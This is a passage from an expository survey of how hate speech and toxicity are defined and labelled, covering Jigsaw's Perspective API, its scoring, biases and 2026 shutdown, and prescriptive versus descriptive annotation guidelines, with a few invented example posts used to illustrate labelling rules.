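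Wang and colleagues argue that no single definition can serve every purpose. They borrow the sociologist Max Weber's idea of an "ideal type", a deliberately simplified picture of a social phenomenon that emphasises the features that matter for a particular inquiry and leaves out others. On this view, every definition of hate speech reflects someone's purpose and values. Someone studying political propaganda needs a definition that captures antisemitic conspiracy theories in coded language, while a moderator needs one that fits the platform's rules, which may change. Wang and colleagues therefore ask researchers to document their assumptions and to judge a dataset by how well it suits its intended use.

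The European Union's criminal law and Meta's rules serve different purposes, and they define hate speech differently for reasons that no annotation project can settle. But different purposes do not explain why Waseem and Hovy put "offensive" first in a list for identifying hate speech, or why a Jigsaw comment can be labelled identity hate without being labelled toxic. Documentation alone would not have fixed the Jigsaw data either, because the annotators did not follow the documented relation between the two labels.

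Attempts to clarify the terms can add to the confusion. Pachinger and colleagues compared 23 papers and exposed many contradictions, but they attribute "targets disadvantaged social groups in a potentially harmful manner" to Davidson and colleagues as a definition of offensiveness. In the original, those words describe hate speech, which Davidson and colleagues were trying to distinguish from offensive language. When Pachinger and colleagues counted examples, they also merged "identity attack" with "personal attack", which lost the difference between hate speech and other abuse. Putting datasets into one file format is much easier than making their labels comparable. Pachinger and colleagues report that a project by Risch and colleagues automatically combined 43 datasets into 57 subclasses of toxicity but gave little detail on what the labels meant.

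As a partial compromise, annotators could use a parallel scheme, recording separately whether a text attacks someone, whether the target is a person or a group, which characteristic the attack concerns, how severe it is, whether the text contains profanity and whether the writer endorses or condemns the words. Researchers could then apply different definitions without relabelling the texts. One using the EU's definition could select incitement based on the characteristics listed in EU law, while one using the UN's could also include milder disparagement based on any identity characteristic.

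Asking several questions about each text gives annotators more work and more chances to disagree. Even with OLID's three short questions, two annotators gave the same answers at every level only about 60% of the time. The other answers are also not useful until someone decides what counts as an attack, and that decision brings back much of the original dispute.

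## How the Perspective API defined and scored toxicity

Many researchers measured abuse by sending their texts to Jigsaw's Perspective API instead of annotating the texts themselves. The service launched in 2017 and returned scores between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Publishers such as the *New York Times* built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw will close the service at the end of 2026, but more than 200 papers have used its scores, and their readers will still need to know what those scores meant.

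### From a comment to a score

Perspective scored six attributes for general use. Votta's *peRspective* (2019), a package for using the service from the programming language R, reproduces Jigsaw's definitions in its documentation. In slightly shortened form, they are:

| Attribute | Definition |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make people leave a discussion |
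| Severe toxicity | Very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful, or otherwise very likely to make a user leave or stop sharing their views; less sensitive to mild cases such as friendly swearing |
| Identity attack | Negative or hateful towards someone because of their identity |
| Insult | Insulting, inflammatory or negative towards a person or group |
| Profanity | Swear words, curse words or other obscene language |
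| Threat | Describes an intention to inflict pain, injury or violence on a person or group |

Identity attack comes closest to hate speech, but its definition doesn't list protected characteristics and sets a low threshold by including "negative" comments. Read literally, the definition of an insult covers any criticism of a person, however fair. Hartmann and colleagues complain that Jigsaw never explained how the narrower attributes relate to toxicity or whether they cover all of it. A polite comment that is very likely to drive people away meets the definition of severe toxicity but may not meet the one for toxicity.

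Perspective's models learned the attributes from comments that crowdworkers had rated. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, pieced together the process from interviews, documentation and published code. At least ten workers rated each comment on a four-point scale: very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic. They also answered yes-or-no questions about profanity, sexual content, identity attacks, insults and threats. Jigsaw combined each comment's ratings into a single label and trained neural networks to predict the labels. It derived severe toxicity from the "very toxic" ratings rather than from a separate question.

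Jigsaw also built experimental attributes from 16 million comments that the *New York Times* had moderated. One estimated how likely the newspaper's moderators were to reject a comment. This attribute didn't require a definition of toxicity, but its scores depended on one newspaper's standards for discussion.

The raters and the models saw each comment without the conversation around it, so "You're an idiot, Mark" got the same score whether Mark's brother or a stranger wrote it. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to take context into account. Jigsaw's *Research* summarises a study in which seeing the context led annotators to change a significant number of their judgments, in both directions, but giving it to classifiers did not make them more accurate.

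Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Jigsaw did not document.

### Two rules for the same word

Jigsaw defined toxicity differently for the public and for its raters. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to make someone leave a discussion. The raters' instructions, which Rieder and Skop quote, describe a comment that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues point out that the public definition requires both conditions, while the raters could apply the label if either was met.

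One of the sample comments in Votta's documentation shows the difference: "Annoying and irrelevant! I'd rather watch the paint drying on the wall!"

| Rule | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable? | Likely to make someone leave? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public definition: both required | Yes | Probably not | Not toxic |
| Raters' instructions: either is enough | Yes | No need to ask | Toxic |

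The polite claim that people of some faith are inferior may not seem rude to a rater who judges by tone, but it could well make believers leave the discussion. That is enough to make the comment toxic under the raters' rule, but under the public rule it is toxic only if "disrespectful" covers a comment's meaning as well as its tone.

The two rules can produce very different totals. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comments are rude, 40 are likely to make someone leave the discussion, and 30 are both. The public definition classifies only the 30 comments that meet both conditions as toxic, while the raters' instructions classify all 110 that meet at least one as toxic.

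Nobody has measured how many of Perspective's training labels depended on this difference. Some raters may have followed the eight examples in the instructions or their own understanding of toxicity. The wording is also ambiguous, since "otherwise" could imply that rude comments are a typical example of comments that make people leave. Even on that reading, a rater who found a comment rude had no reason to ask separately whether anyone would leave.

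Toxic comments may drive some people away while keeping others engaged. Jigsaw cited a Pew Research Center survey in which 27% of American internet users had decided not to post something after seeing someone harassed. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media. They also cite Saveski, Roy and Roy's *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021), which found that toxic conversations had larger and deeper trees of replies. These findings are compatible with Pew's, because an insult can start a long quarrel between a few people while others decide to stay out of it, and a count of replies does not include those who kept quiet. A single score for "likely to make people leave" cannot show that a comment has both effects.

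### What a score means

Jigsaw described a score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive a comment as having a given attribute. The table below shows scores for six sample comments from Votta's documentation, one of them shortened. The last two columns apply two possible thresholds to those scores.

| Comment | Toxicity | Severe toxicity | Toxic at 0.5? | Toxic at 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
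| "You wrote this? Wow. This is dumb and childish, please go f**** yourself." | 0.959 | 0.846 | Yes | Yes |
| "... The commenter is just an idiot" | 0.932 | 0.534 | Yes | Yes |
| "What the hell is going on?" | 0.605 | 0.319 | Yes | No |
| "Annoying and irrelevant! I'd rather watch the paint drying on the wall!" | 0.350 | 0.137 | No | No |
| "Please. I don't get it. Explain it again" | 0.073 | 0.026 | No | No |
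| "This goes even further!" | 0.065 | 0.025 | No | No |

A toxicity score estimates how likely readers are to call a comment toxic, not how severe the comment is. The first two comments have almost the same score, although the first is much more hostile, because people recognise a mild insult as easily as a vicious one. The severe toxicity score separates the two comments better, but it is also an estimate of likelihood, in this case that a comment belongs to the severe class.

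Some papers also wrongly treat a score as the share of people who would find a comment toxic. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) explains a score of 0.7 as meaning that 7 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic, and *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) explains 0.6 as meaning that 6 out of 10 raters judged it toxic. Jigsaw's description makes the mistake understandable. But no raters had seen the comments being scored, and a model can give a middling score because it does not recognise a word that every reader would find offensive.

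The scores are also a poor guide to prevalence, the share of comments that are toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic. Real discussions have far fewer. In a collection of 1.8 million news comments, raters found 8% toxic, as Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, reported. If a score s is a correct probability for the half-toxic dataset, Bayes' rule converts it into a probability p for a forum where the toxic share is π:

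p = sπ ÷ (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

With π at 0.08, a score of 0.7 corresponds to a probability of about 0.17, and a score of 0.9 to about 0.44. Most comments that score exactly 0.7 would therefore not be toxic. The calculation assumes that toxic and harmless comments on the forum resemble those in Jigsaw's dataset, an assumption outsiders cannot check. The scores can be interpreted as probabilities for an even mixture of toxic and harmless comments, although most users needed a different probability. Hartmann and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they write that the scores correspond to no interpretable quantity.

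The share of comments that count as toxic also depends on the threshold. In the table of sample comments, half count as toxic at a threshold of 0.5 and a third at 0.7. Lowering the threshold catches more toxic comments but also flags more harmless ones. According to Hartmann and colleagues, researchers often used 0.7, in many cases without reporting or justifying it. Saveski and colleagues instead paid three crowdworkers to label each of 3,000 random tweets using Perspective's definition of toxicity, then tuned the threshold to those labels.

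Careful tuning does not help if harmless comments about some groups score higher than toxic comments about anything else. Borkan and colleagues tested an early version of Perspective on simple template sentences, half of them toxic. They calculated how often a toxic sentence from the general pool scored higher than a harmless sentence containing a given identity term. The toxic sentence scored higher only 43% of the time when the term was "homosexual", which is worse than chance, and 57% of the time when it was "gay".

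The model had probably learned the association from its training data, because people often use these words in attacks. In the news comments, raters labelled as toxic 28% of the comments that mentioned gay people, compared with 8% of all comments. Jigsaw added harmless texts containing such terms to the training data, and in a 2018 version the two figures rose to 91% and 84%. On real comments, the model improved mostly on short ones.

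### What researchers used the scores for

Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases and the origins of the datasets they rescored, and found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. One researcher sorted the papers by purpose, with a language model as a check.

| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparing Perspective with other classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating the output of language models | 61 |
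| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering the training data of language models | 29 |
| Criticising Perspective itself | 18 |

Researchers used Perspective as a measure in three ways. Some, such as Saveski and colleagues, used it to measure toxicity and reported the results as toxicity. This is the use Jigsaw intended, although the results still depend on Jigsaw's definition.

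Other researchers used Perspective's identity attack score as a proxy for hate speech and told readers that the two differ. This is a reasonable compromise when no better tool is available, because the concepts overlap and readers can judge how far to trust the proxy.

The remaining papers were about hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models, but measured toxicity without mentioning the difference. Hartmann and colleagues consider this the most serious problem and cite Kim and colleagues (2021) and Frimer and colleagues (2023) as examples. They do not count the papers in each group, so their review shows that the mistake recurs but not how common it is.

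Some studies openly combine several related attributes, which is better than relabelling one as hate speech. *Collective moderation*, a study of hate in German-language discussions, averages the scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, profanity, insult and identity attack, on the grounds that these are the closest to hate speech. But an average gives profanity as much weight as identity attack. Suppose a cheerful sentence full of swear words scores 0.7, 0.3, 0.9, 0.2 and 0 on the five attributes, while the polite claim about a faith scores 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.3 and 0.7. The cheerful sentence averages 0.42 and the claim only 0.30, so the measure ranks swearing above hate speech.

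Those scores are invented, but *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) shows the same pattern in real comments. It compares Perspective's scores with people's ratings and categorizes the comments on which they differed most. Among comments that Perspective scored high but people did not find toxic, 82% contained profanity (for example, "Damn cultural colloquialisms being all complicated and stuff"). Among comments that Perspective scored low but people found toxic, identity attacks were the largest group, at 39%. A researcher who uses toxicity scores to measure hate speech is therefore likely to count some swearing as hate speech and miss some of the actual hate speech.

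Mihaljević and Steffen's *How toxic is antisemitism?* (2023) justifies using the scores by arguing that toxicity, although a broad and ambiguous term, includes antisemitic speech. The concept does include it, but that doesn't mean the score will detect it, and Hartmann and colleagues summarise the result as detection "only at a very basic level". Antisemitic writers often use coded expressions, and Nogara and colleagues' *Toxic Bias* (2023) describes an experiment in which well-known codes substantially lowered toxicity scores.

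### What the mistakes cost

In the clearest test of toxicity as a measure of political incivility, Gervais and colleagues (2025) compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human judgments of incivility. Hartmann and colleagues report that no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33. If precision and recall were both 0.33, about two thirds of the flagged tweets would be civil, and about two thirds of the uncivil tweets would go unflagged.

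F1 falls when the target class is rare, so the poor result may partly reflect how seldom politicians are uncivil on Twitter. Whatever the cause, a social scientist who counted flagged tweets would be counting mostly errors, and a change in the count over time could come from a change in vocabulary. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) had earlier tested Perspective on hand-labelled news and included a warning in its subtitle, "Proceed with Caution".

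Jigsaw also retrained its models without letting users choose a version or giving them a full record of changes. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) showed how this affected RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings used to test whether language models continue them with something toxic. Hartmann and colleagues report that when Pozzobon's team ran the same openings through a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%.

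Rescoring also changed the order of the 37 language models on the toxicity test in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks. Anyone who compared a new model's fresh scores with an older model's published ones could have mistaken Perspective's retraining for progress in safety. The newer scores may well have been more accurate, and a tool that never changes would miss new slurs, but comparisons across versions were misleading because nobody could identify which version had produced a score.

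Developers of language models could also build Perspective's errors into their products. Perspective tended to over-flag African-American English, so a developer who filtered training data by its scores would remove many harmless sentences in that dialect, and the resulting model would learn less of it. If the developer then used Perspective to grade the model, the model would score better by avoiding the dialect. Hartmann and colleagues describe this cycle and cite examples of each step, but they have not measured how much it changed any particular model.

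### The case for Perspective

Perspective was free and fast, and it didn't require researchers to prepare the text. It covered 18 languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian, for which researchers had few alternatives, but its quality varied by language. Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Nogara and colleagues found that Perspective scored German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

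Jigsaw was more open than most companies. It published datasets, research papers, guidance on thresholds and a description of the English toxicity model. When it found in its own tests that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" received high toxicity scores, it published the finding and ran a public competition to reduce the bias. But outsiders could only measure a bias, not explain it, because they could not find out who the annotators were or exactly which texts the annotators had rated. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this partial openness makes Perspective look worse than closed competitors, whose failures outsiders cannot study.

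Perspective performed very poorly on real-world posts, but it outperformed academic hate speech models. Researchers therefore had good reason to choose it over a classifier trained on a few thousand tweets.

Much of the criticism also concerns uses that Jigsaw did not recommend. Rieder and Skop note that it advised against fully automated moderation and against using scores to judge a person's character. Many publishers used Perspective to sort comments for human moderators, who only need the worst comments to come first, so it matters little to them whether a score of 0.7 means 70% or 17%. The faults were more serious for researchers who reported what share of a discussion was toxic, because their results depended on the actual values of the scores.

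### The closure and what could replace it

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI, lower demand for a separate toxicity tool and its own shift to other problems. It offers no help with moving to another service and recommends no particular replacement. It says only that various tools took inspiration from Perspective.

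To preserve some of Perspective's scores, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through it between May and August 2026 and released scores on all six attributes for 5.9 million texts. The release contains scores and record numbers, so users have to get the texts from the original datasets. Researchers will be able to compare a new classifier with Perspective as it was in mid-2026, but they can't use the release to score new texts or recover the scores from earlier versions that most published papers used. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models and annotation guidelines, which would make it possible to score new texts and perhaps recover some of the earlier scores.

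They also propose ten requirements for a successor. Five are technical. Every result should name a fixed version of the tool, the makers should state what it measures and where it stops being valid, the tool should accept context, its scores should reflect how far people agree, and its accuracy should be reported for each language. The other five concern who runs it. The tool should be independent of any one company, have open models and data, give affected communities a say, undergo regular outside audits and have several sources of funding. They want separate tools for separate concepts instead of another general toxicity score. Separate tools would make it harder to pass off rudeness as hate speech.

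No such tool exists yet. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so it reflects much of Jigsaw's concept of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service has 13 fixed categories, and OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* defines toxic content as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and doesn't mention people leaving a discussion. That removes the conflict between "and" and "or", but it also means a single rude word can count as toxic. Google Cloud has a separate category for derogatory comments about identity or protected attributes, which is closer to hate speech.

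Staff at Discourse, a company whose forum software had a Perspective plugin, tell users to switch to general language models, which each community can instruct to suit its own rules. Safety classifiers such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma also take their definitions from written instructions. An operator can therefore have these models flag attacks on protected groups but not swearing, a choice Perspective's toxicity score never allowed. But researchers who write different instructions will again measure different things. Hartmann and colleagues also warn that people document their prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw documented its models. For now, they recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers whose version and calibration researchers can report.

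## Guidelines that impose one definition and guidelines that collect many views

Researchers who collect human labels can ask all annotators to apply one definition, or they can ask each person for an opinion. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call these approaches prescriptive and descriptive annotation. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.) They borrowed the terms from linguistics, where prescriptive grammar sets rules for how people should speak and descriptive work records how they do.

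Röttger and colleagues argue that dataset makers should choose one of the two approaches deliberately and tell users which they chose, because the choice determines how the labels can be used. They don't consider either approach better in general.

### What each approach is good for

Prescriptive annotation suits a company that has to enforce its own rules. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower leaked in 2021 ran to 300 pages. A classifier that helps enforce such rules should follow them even where many users would disagree with them. If two annotators disagree about a post, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. Inter-annotator agreement is therefore a useful, if noisy, measure of quality, and the dataset's makers can resolve a disagreement by correcting the label or rewriting the rule.

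Descriptive annotation works like an opinion survey about individual texts. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries in which views on the harm done by sexually explicit language varied widely, while people in all eight considered support for mass murder very harmful. Platforms can use such results to learn which of their rules will be controversial. Researchers can also train models to predict the spread of opinion, or use the spread to estimate how acceptable users would find a moderation decision.

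When two annotators disagree in a descriptive project, both may have answered correctly or one may have misread the post, and the labels alone don't show which happened. A survey of views also needs many respondents, but most datasets have about three to five annotators per text. One toxicity study collected ratings from 641 people, but for only 15 texts.

| | Prescriptive | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|
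| Question for annotators | Does this post meet our criteria? | Do you find this post hateful? |
| Main use | Training and testing classifiers that apply one policy | Studying and modelling differences of opinion |
| Meaning of disagreement | An annotator's error or a fault in the guidelines | A difference of opinion, or an error |
| Meaning of high agreement | Annotators applied the guidelines consistently | Opinions about these texts are similar |
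| Effect of a majority vote | Can correct individual errors | Hides minority opinions |

Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, considers both kinds of guidelines for an imagined dataset about sexual minorities. For a moderation system, Bhandari recommends precise rules based on local hate speech law and correctly labelled examples. For research into the range of opinion, Bhandari suggests asking annotators, "In your opinion, do you consider this text hateful towards sexual minorities?"

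But Bhandari's definition for the same project also requires a hateful text to contain a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur. An annotator who found a text hateful without any of these would not know whether to follow the definition or their own opinion.

### Datasets that follow neither approach

Röttger and colleagues argue that most dataset makers had left this conflict unresolved and ended up in "an undesirable middle ground", where the labels neither record an interpretable range of opinion nor follow one definition consistently. Röttger (2023) revises the argument in *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models*, adding that these dataset makers still reduce annotators' answers to a majority label.

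Some arithmetic shows the damage. Suppose 40% of people consider a certain kind of joke hateful, the guidelines have no rule about it, and three annotators chosen at random label each example. At least two of the three will call a joke hateful with this probability:

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 0.35

The dataset will label about a third of the jokes hateful and the rest harmless, although the jokes are alike. A classifier cannot learn a consistent policy from these labels. They are also no use as a survey of opinion, because the majority labels don't show that annotators disagreed about every joke.

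Röttger and colleagues placed 11 English datasets on a scale from descriptive to prescriptive. Five of them appear earlier in this account of the field:

| Dataset | Instructions to annotators | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Eleven criteria, some open to opinion, such as whether a hashtag is "problematic" | Neither |
| Davidson and colleagues | A short definition that refers to intent, and an explanatory paragraph | Neither |
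| OLID | Some formal criteria, such as profanity, but very brief guidelines | Moderately prescriptive |
| Founta and colleagues | Detailed definitions, revised to increase agreement | Moderately prescriptive |
| Caselli and colleagues | A short decision tree, with discussion of disagreements | Moderately prescriptive |

Davidson and colleagues also told annotators to think about the context in which a tweet might appear. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) criticises this instruction for making the task more subjective, because each annotator has to imagine a context.

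The list only partly supports the claim that most datasets fall in the middle. Röttger and colleagues judged that five of the 11 clearly followed one approach and that four more did so moderately. But the two that followed neither were among the most widely used, and calling OLID "moderately prescriptive" is generous, because very brief guidelines like OLID's did badly in their own experiment.

### The experiment with 60 annotators

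Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 crowdworkers in the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets from the dataset by Davidson and colleagues as hateful or not hateful. By majority vote, the original annotators had labelled half of these tweets hateful and half not hateful. To encourage disagreement, Röttger and colleagues chose tweets that had divided the original annotators two to one.

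All three prompts began by asking the annotator to imagine coming across the post on social media. The rest of each prompt depended on the group.

| Group | Question | Further instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Give your own opinion and disregard what others might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Judge objectively, disregard your own feelings and consult the full guidelines through a link | 93.7% | 0.78 |
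| Control | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group, such as women, or people for belonging to one | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa but allows for more than two annotators. The descriptive group's 73.9% sounds respectable until one works out how much agreement to expect by chance. If e is the expected agreement, then:

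0.20 = (0.739 − e) ÷ (1 − e)

e = (0.739 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.67

Two annotators would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance, because the group used one label much more often than the other. The actual figure is only seven points higher, out of a possible 33. If, for each tweet, three of the 20 annotators picked at random chose "hateful" and the other 17 chose "not hateful", pairs of annotators would still agree 73% of the time, even though the content of the tweets had no effect on the labels.

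An expected agreement of 0.67 also implies that the descriptive group chose one of the two labels about 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² is 0.68. The same calculation gives about 80% for the control group and 83% for the prescriptive group. Kappa does not show which label was more common, but either way the new annotators' labels were far from the even split in the original majority votes.

The full guidelines made agreement much higher. The prescriptive group's kappa was 0.78, significantly higher than the descriptive group's and just short of Krippendorff's suggested minimum of 0.80. This result suggests that crowdworkers can follow detailed guidelines, although Wang and colleagues recommend small, carefully chosen teams for prescriptive work and crowdworkers for descriptive work.

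By contrast, the control group's short definition did no better than asking people for their opinions. A one-sentence definition leaves annotators to decide what counts as abusive, or whether a slur in a joke attacks anyone. According to *An Information Retrieval Approach*, most dataset makers had defined their categories without explaining how to interpret them, so the labels in many older datasets may reflect personal opinion much more than their published definitions suggest.

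### How far the result can be trusted

The low agreement in two of the groups could mean that annotators answered carelessly. Röttger replies that the descriptive and control groups did not differ systematically in which tweets they disagreed about, and that random answers would have produced differences. This is weak evidence against carelessness, because two groups answering at random would not differ systematically either. A strong correlation between the groups' disagreements would have been better evidence.

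With 20 annotators and 200 tweets, purely random labels would nearly always produce a kappa within 0.02 of zero. The kappas here were 0.20 and 0.15, so the content of the tweets did affect the annotators' answers, though a few careless annotators in each group could still have lowered the kappas.

The prescriptive and control groups differed in more than their guidelines. As printed in the paper's appendix, only the prescriptive group's prompt told annotators to judge objectively and disregard their feelings. That instruction probably does not explain most of the 0.63 gap in kappa, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the guidelines. The experiment also tested only one set of guidelines, so it cannot show whether the rules, the examples or the amount of detail raised agreement.

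The kappas are a poor guide to ordinary data because the tweets were chosen for being divisive. Annotators can agree closely on easy texts even with minimal guidelines. For example, *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) reports a kappa of 0.93 for short sentences written as clear-cut tests for classifiers. Its ten annotators had all worked on hate speech data before and had labelled 100 practice cases with feedback, which probably also helped. The gap between the groups would almost certainly be smaller on a random sample of tweets, because nobody considers most tweets hateful.

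All 60 annotators were in the UK and all 200 tweets were in English. Repeating the study in other languages, with other guidelines and less divisive posts, would show how widely the result holds.

### One rule applied to a borderline post

HateCheck's published rules show what detailed guidelines can add to a one-sentence definition. Röttger and colleagues define hate speech in almost the same way as the definition the control group saw, but they also list the characteristics that make a group protected: age, disability, gender identity, familial status, pregnancy, race, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation. They also give the correct label for many kinds of difficult sentence, with examples.

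Under one of these rules, a post that quotes or refers to hate speech in order to denounce it is not hateful. Such posts are a kind of contrastive non-hate. The table applies this rule to five invented posts.

| Post | Does it contain abuse of a protected group? | Does the writer denounce the abuse? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Immigrants are scum." | Yes | No | Hateful |
| "It's shameful to call immigrants scum." | Yes, as a reference | Yes | Not hateful |
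| "Man on my bus just now: 'Immigrants are scum.' He's not wrong." | Yes, as a quotation | No, the writer agrees | Hateful |
| "Man on my bus just now: 'Immigrants are scum.'" | Yes, as a quotation | Unclear | Undecided |
| "Landlords are scum." | No | Does not apply | Not hateful |

The fourth post is the borderline one. The quoted words are abusive and target people for their national origin, so the post contains hate speech. But the writer may be reporting the remark in disgust, with approval or just as something that happened. The rule exempts only denunciations, and the definition leaves unclear whether a bare quotation is an attack, so two annotators who read the same guidelines carefully could label the post differently.

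Under the prescriptive approach, that disagreement is a reason to add a rule, such as "Treat a quotation without comment as not hateful unless something else in the post shows approval." A platform that wants to protect people who report abuse would probably choose this default. One that is more concerned about users disguising hate speech as quotation might choose the opposite. Either rule would raise agreement, but the choice depends on which mistake the platform is more willing to make.

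The post about landlords is easy to label under HateCheck's rules, which treat abuse of professions and other unprotected groups as non-hateful. Even "Death to all capitalists" is non-hateful in HateCheck, and an annotator who disagrees must set that opinion aside. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also uses prescriptive annotation but includes politics among the possible targets of hate. A violent attack on a party's voters could therefore be hate speech under its rules but not under HateCheck's, even if every annotator followed the instructions.

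HateCheck leaves out humour because neither researchers nor the campaigners interviewed for it agreed on when a joke is hateful. It could leave jokes out because its test sentences were written specifically for it. Anyone labelling real posts will come across jokes and needs a rule for them.

### Whose definition the guidelines impose

The experiment measured only how far the annotators agreed with one another. Annotators who agree may be applying a poor definition or misreading an ambiguous rule in the same way. The guideline writers could test for misreading by labelling some of the posts themselves and comparing their labels with the annotators'.

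Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that guidelines encode somebody's belief, and that writing them without marginalised people may exclude their views. They reply that written guidelines at least make the belief visible, so others can examine and challenge it. This is an advantage over a dataset whose labels depend on the unstated opinions of three unknown people. But outsiders can challenge only published guidelines, and publication doesn't give them a say in the rules.

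Röttger acknowledges that the definition used for HateCheck rests on a Western legal consensus about which groups deserve protection. As a contrast, the thesis cites the United Arab Emirates, where the law does not treat sexual orientation as a protected characteristic but does prohibit insults to God, prophets and holy books. Annotators there who followed the HateCheck definition consistently could label abuse based on sexual orientation as hate speech even though local law does not protect that characteristic, and could leave insults to God unlabelled even though local law prohibits them.

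Rules also change. Some labels that were correct under Meta's 2024 rules would be wrong under its 2025 rules, and Wang and colleagues note that X has also changed its policy on transphobic speech.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes guideline-centred annotation, in which annotators record which guideline applies to each text instead of giving only a final label. If a platform drops one of its rules, researchers can find and relabel the posts that depended on it without annotating the whole dataset again. The method cannot help with posts that only a new rule would cover.

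Guidelines also have gaps that revision can never fully close. Röttger and colleagues accept that annotators will always have to use their own judgement on some posts, and that their biases may persist even where a rule exists. They therefore recommend diverse annotators for prescriptive projects too. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) notes that experts may disagree even about how to apply criminal law, which has been refined for centuries.

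### The case for keeping disagreement

Valerio Basile, Federico Cabitza and others have developed perspectivism, which holds that disagreement between annotators is often meaningful rather than a fault, and that datasets should preserve it. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) argues for keeping every annotation because reducing them to one label can suppress minority views. If a few Jewish annotators recognise a coded antisemitic phrase that the others miss, a majority vote will discard their answers. The guidelines may also omit the phrase if no Jewish people helped to write them.

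Perspectivists disagree about how far to take this, and they use their terms inconsistently. In *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), "weak" perspectivism may weight annotators differently but still ends in one label, while "strong" perspectivism keeps the full distribution of answers. In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026), even the weak version keeps the separate labels, and the strong version also uses the disagreement to train, evaluate and explain models. A dataset with a single label per text could therefore count as weakly perspectivist under the first definition but not the second.

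*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* also distinguishes disagreement that better design can resolve from disagreement rooted in who the annotators are. Detailed guidelines removed about three quarters of the disagreement in the 60-annotator experiment, but this does not show that most disagreement about hate speech is resolvable. Members of the prescriptive group agreed about whether tweets met the criteria, and they may have disagreed as much as anyone about whether the tweets were hateful.

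The perspectivist objection is strongest against majority votes on questions of opinion, and Röttger and colleagues agree with it there. They warn that combining descriptive labels into one conceals disagreement and risks discarding minority beliefs. The two sides disagree mainly about what to do when someone needs a single answer. A platform, for example, has to remove a post or leave it up. *Hate Speech Criteria* argues that most hate speech datasets should ideally be prescriptive because their makers built them to train classifiers that give such answers.

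Perspectivists can reply that disagreement is useful even then. Röttger and colleagues cite work on abuse detection in which models that learned each annotator's labels separately predicted the single combined label better than models trained only on the combined label. This is a good reason to keep individual labels, but prescriptive data is still needed because predicting what most annotators think is different from applying a platform's policy.

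Perspectivists also have trouble telling a dissenting view from a mistake. *Structured Disagreement* separates subjectivity (a person's answer depends on their perspective) from reliability (the person answers consistently, whatever their perspective). Asking annotators to label some posts twice would help, because someone who twice calls a post hateful when everyone else disagrees probably means it, whereas someone who changes their answer may have been guessing.

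Newer evidence raises doubts about how well models can represent dissenters. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested several classes of perspectivist algorithm on the largest collection so far of datasets with graded ratings from individual annotators. The algorithms were generally better at predicting annotators who tended to agree with others. They were not significantly better at predicting annotators who had rated more texts, so collecting more labels from each dissenter may not solve the problem. Until models improve, a platform can find out what a minority thinks of a post more reliably by asking members of that minority than by using a model.

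## Who annotates, and what their disagreements consist of

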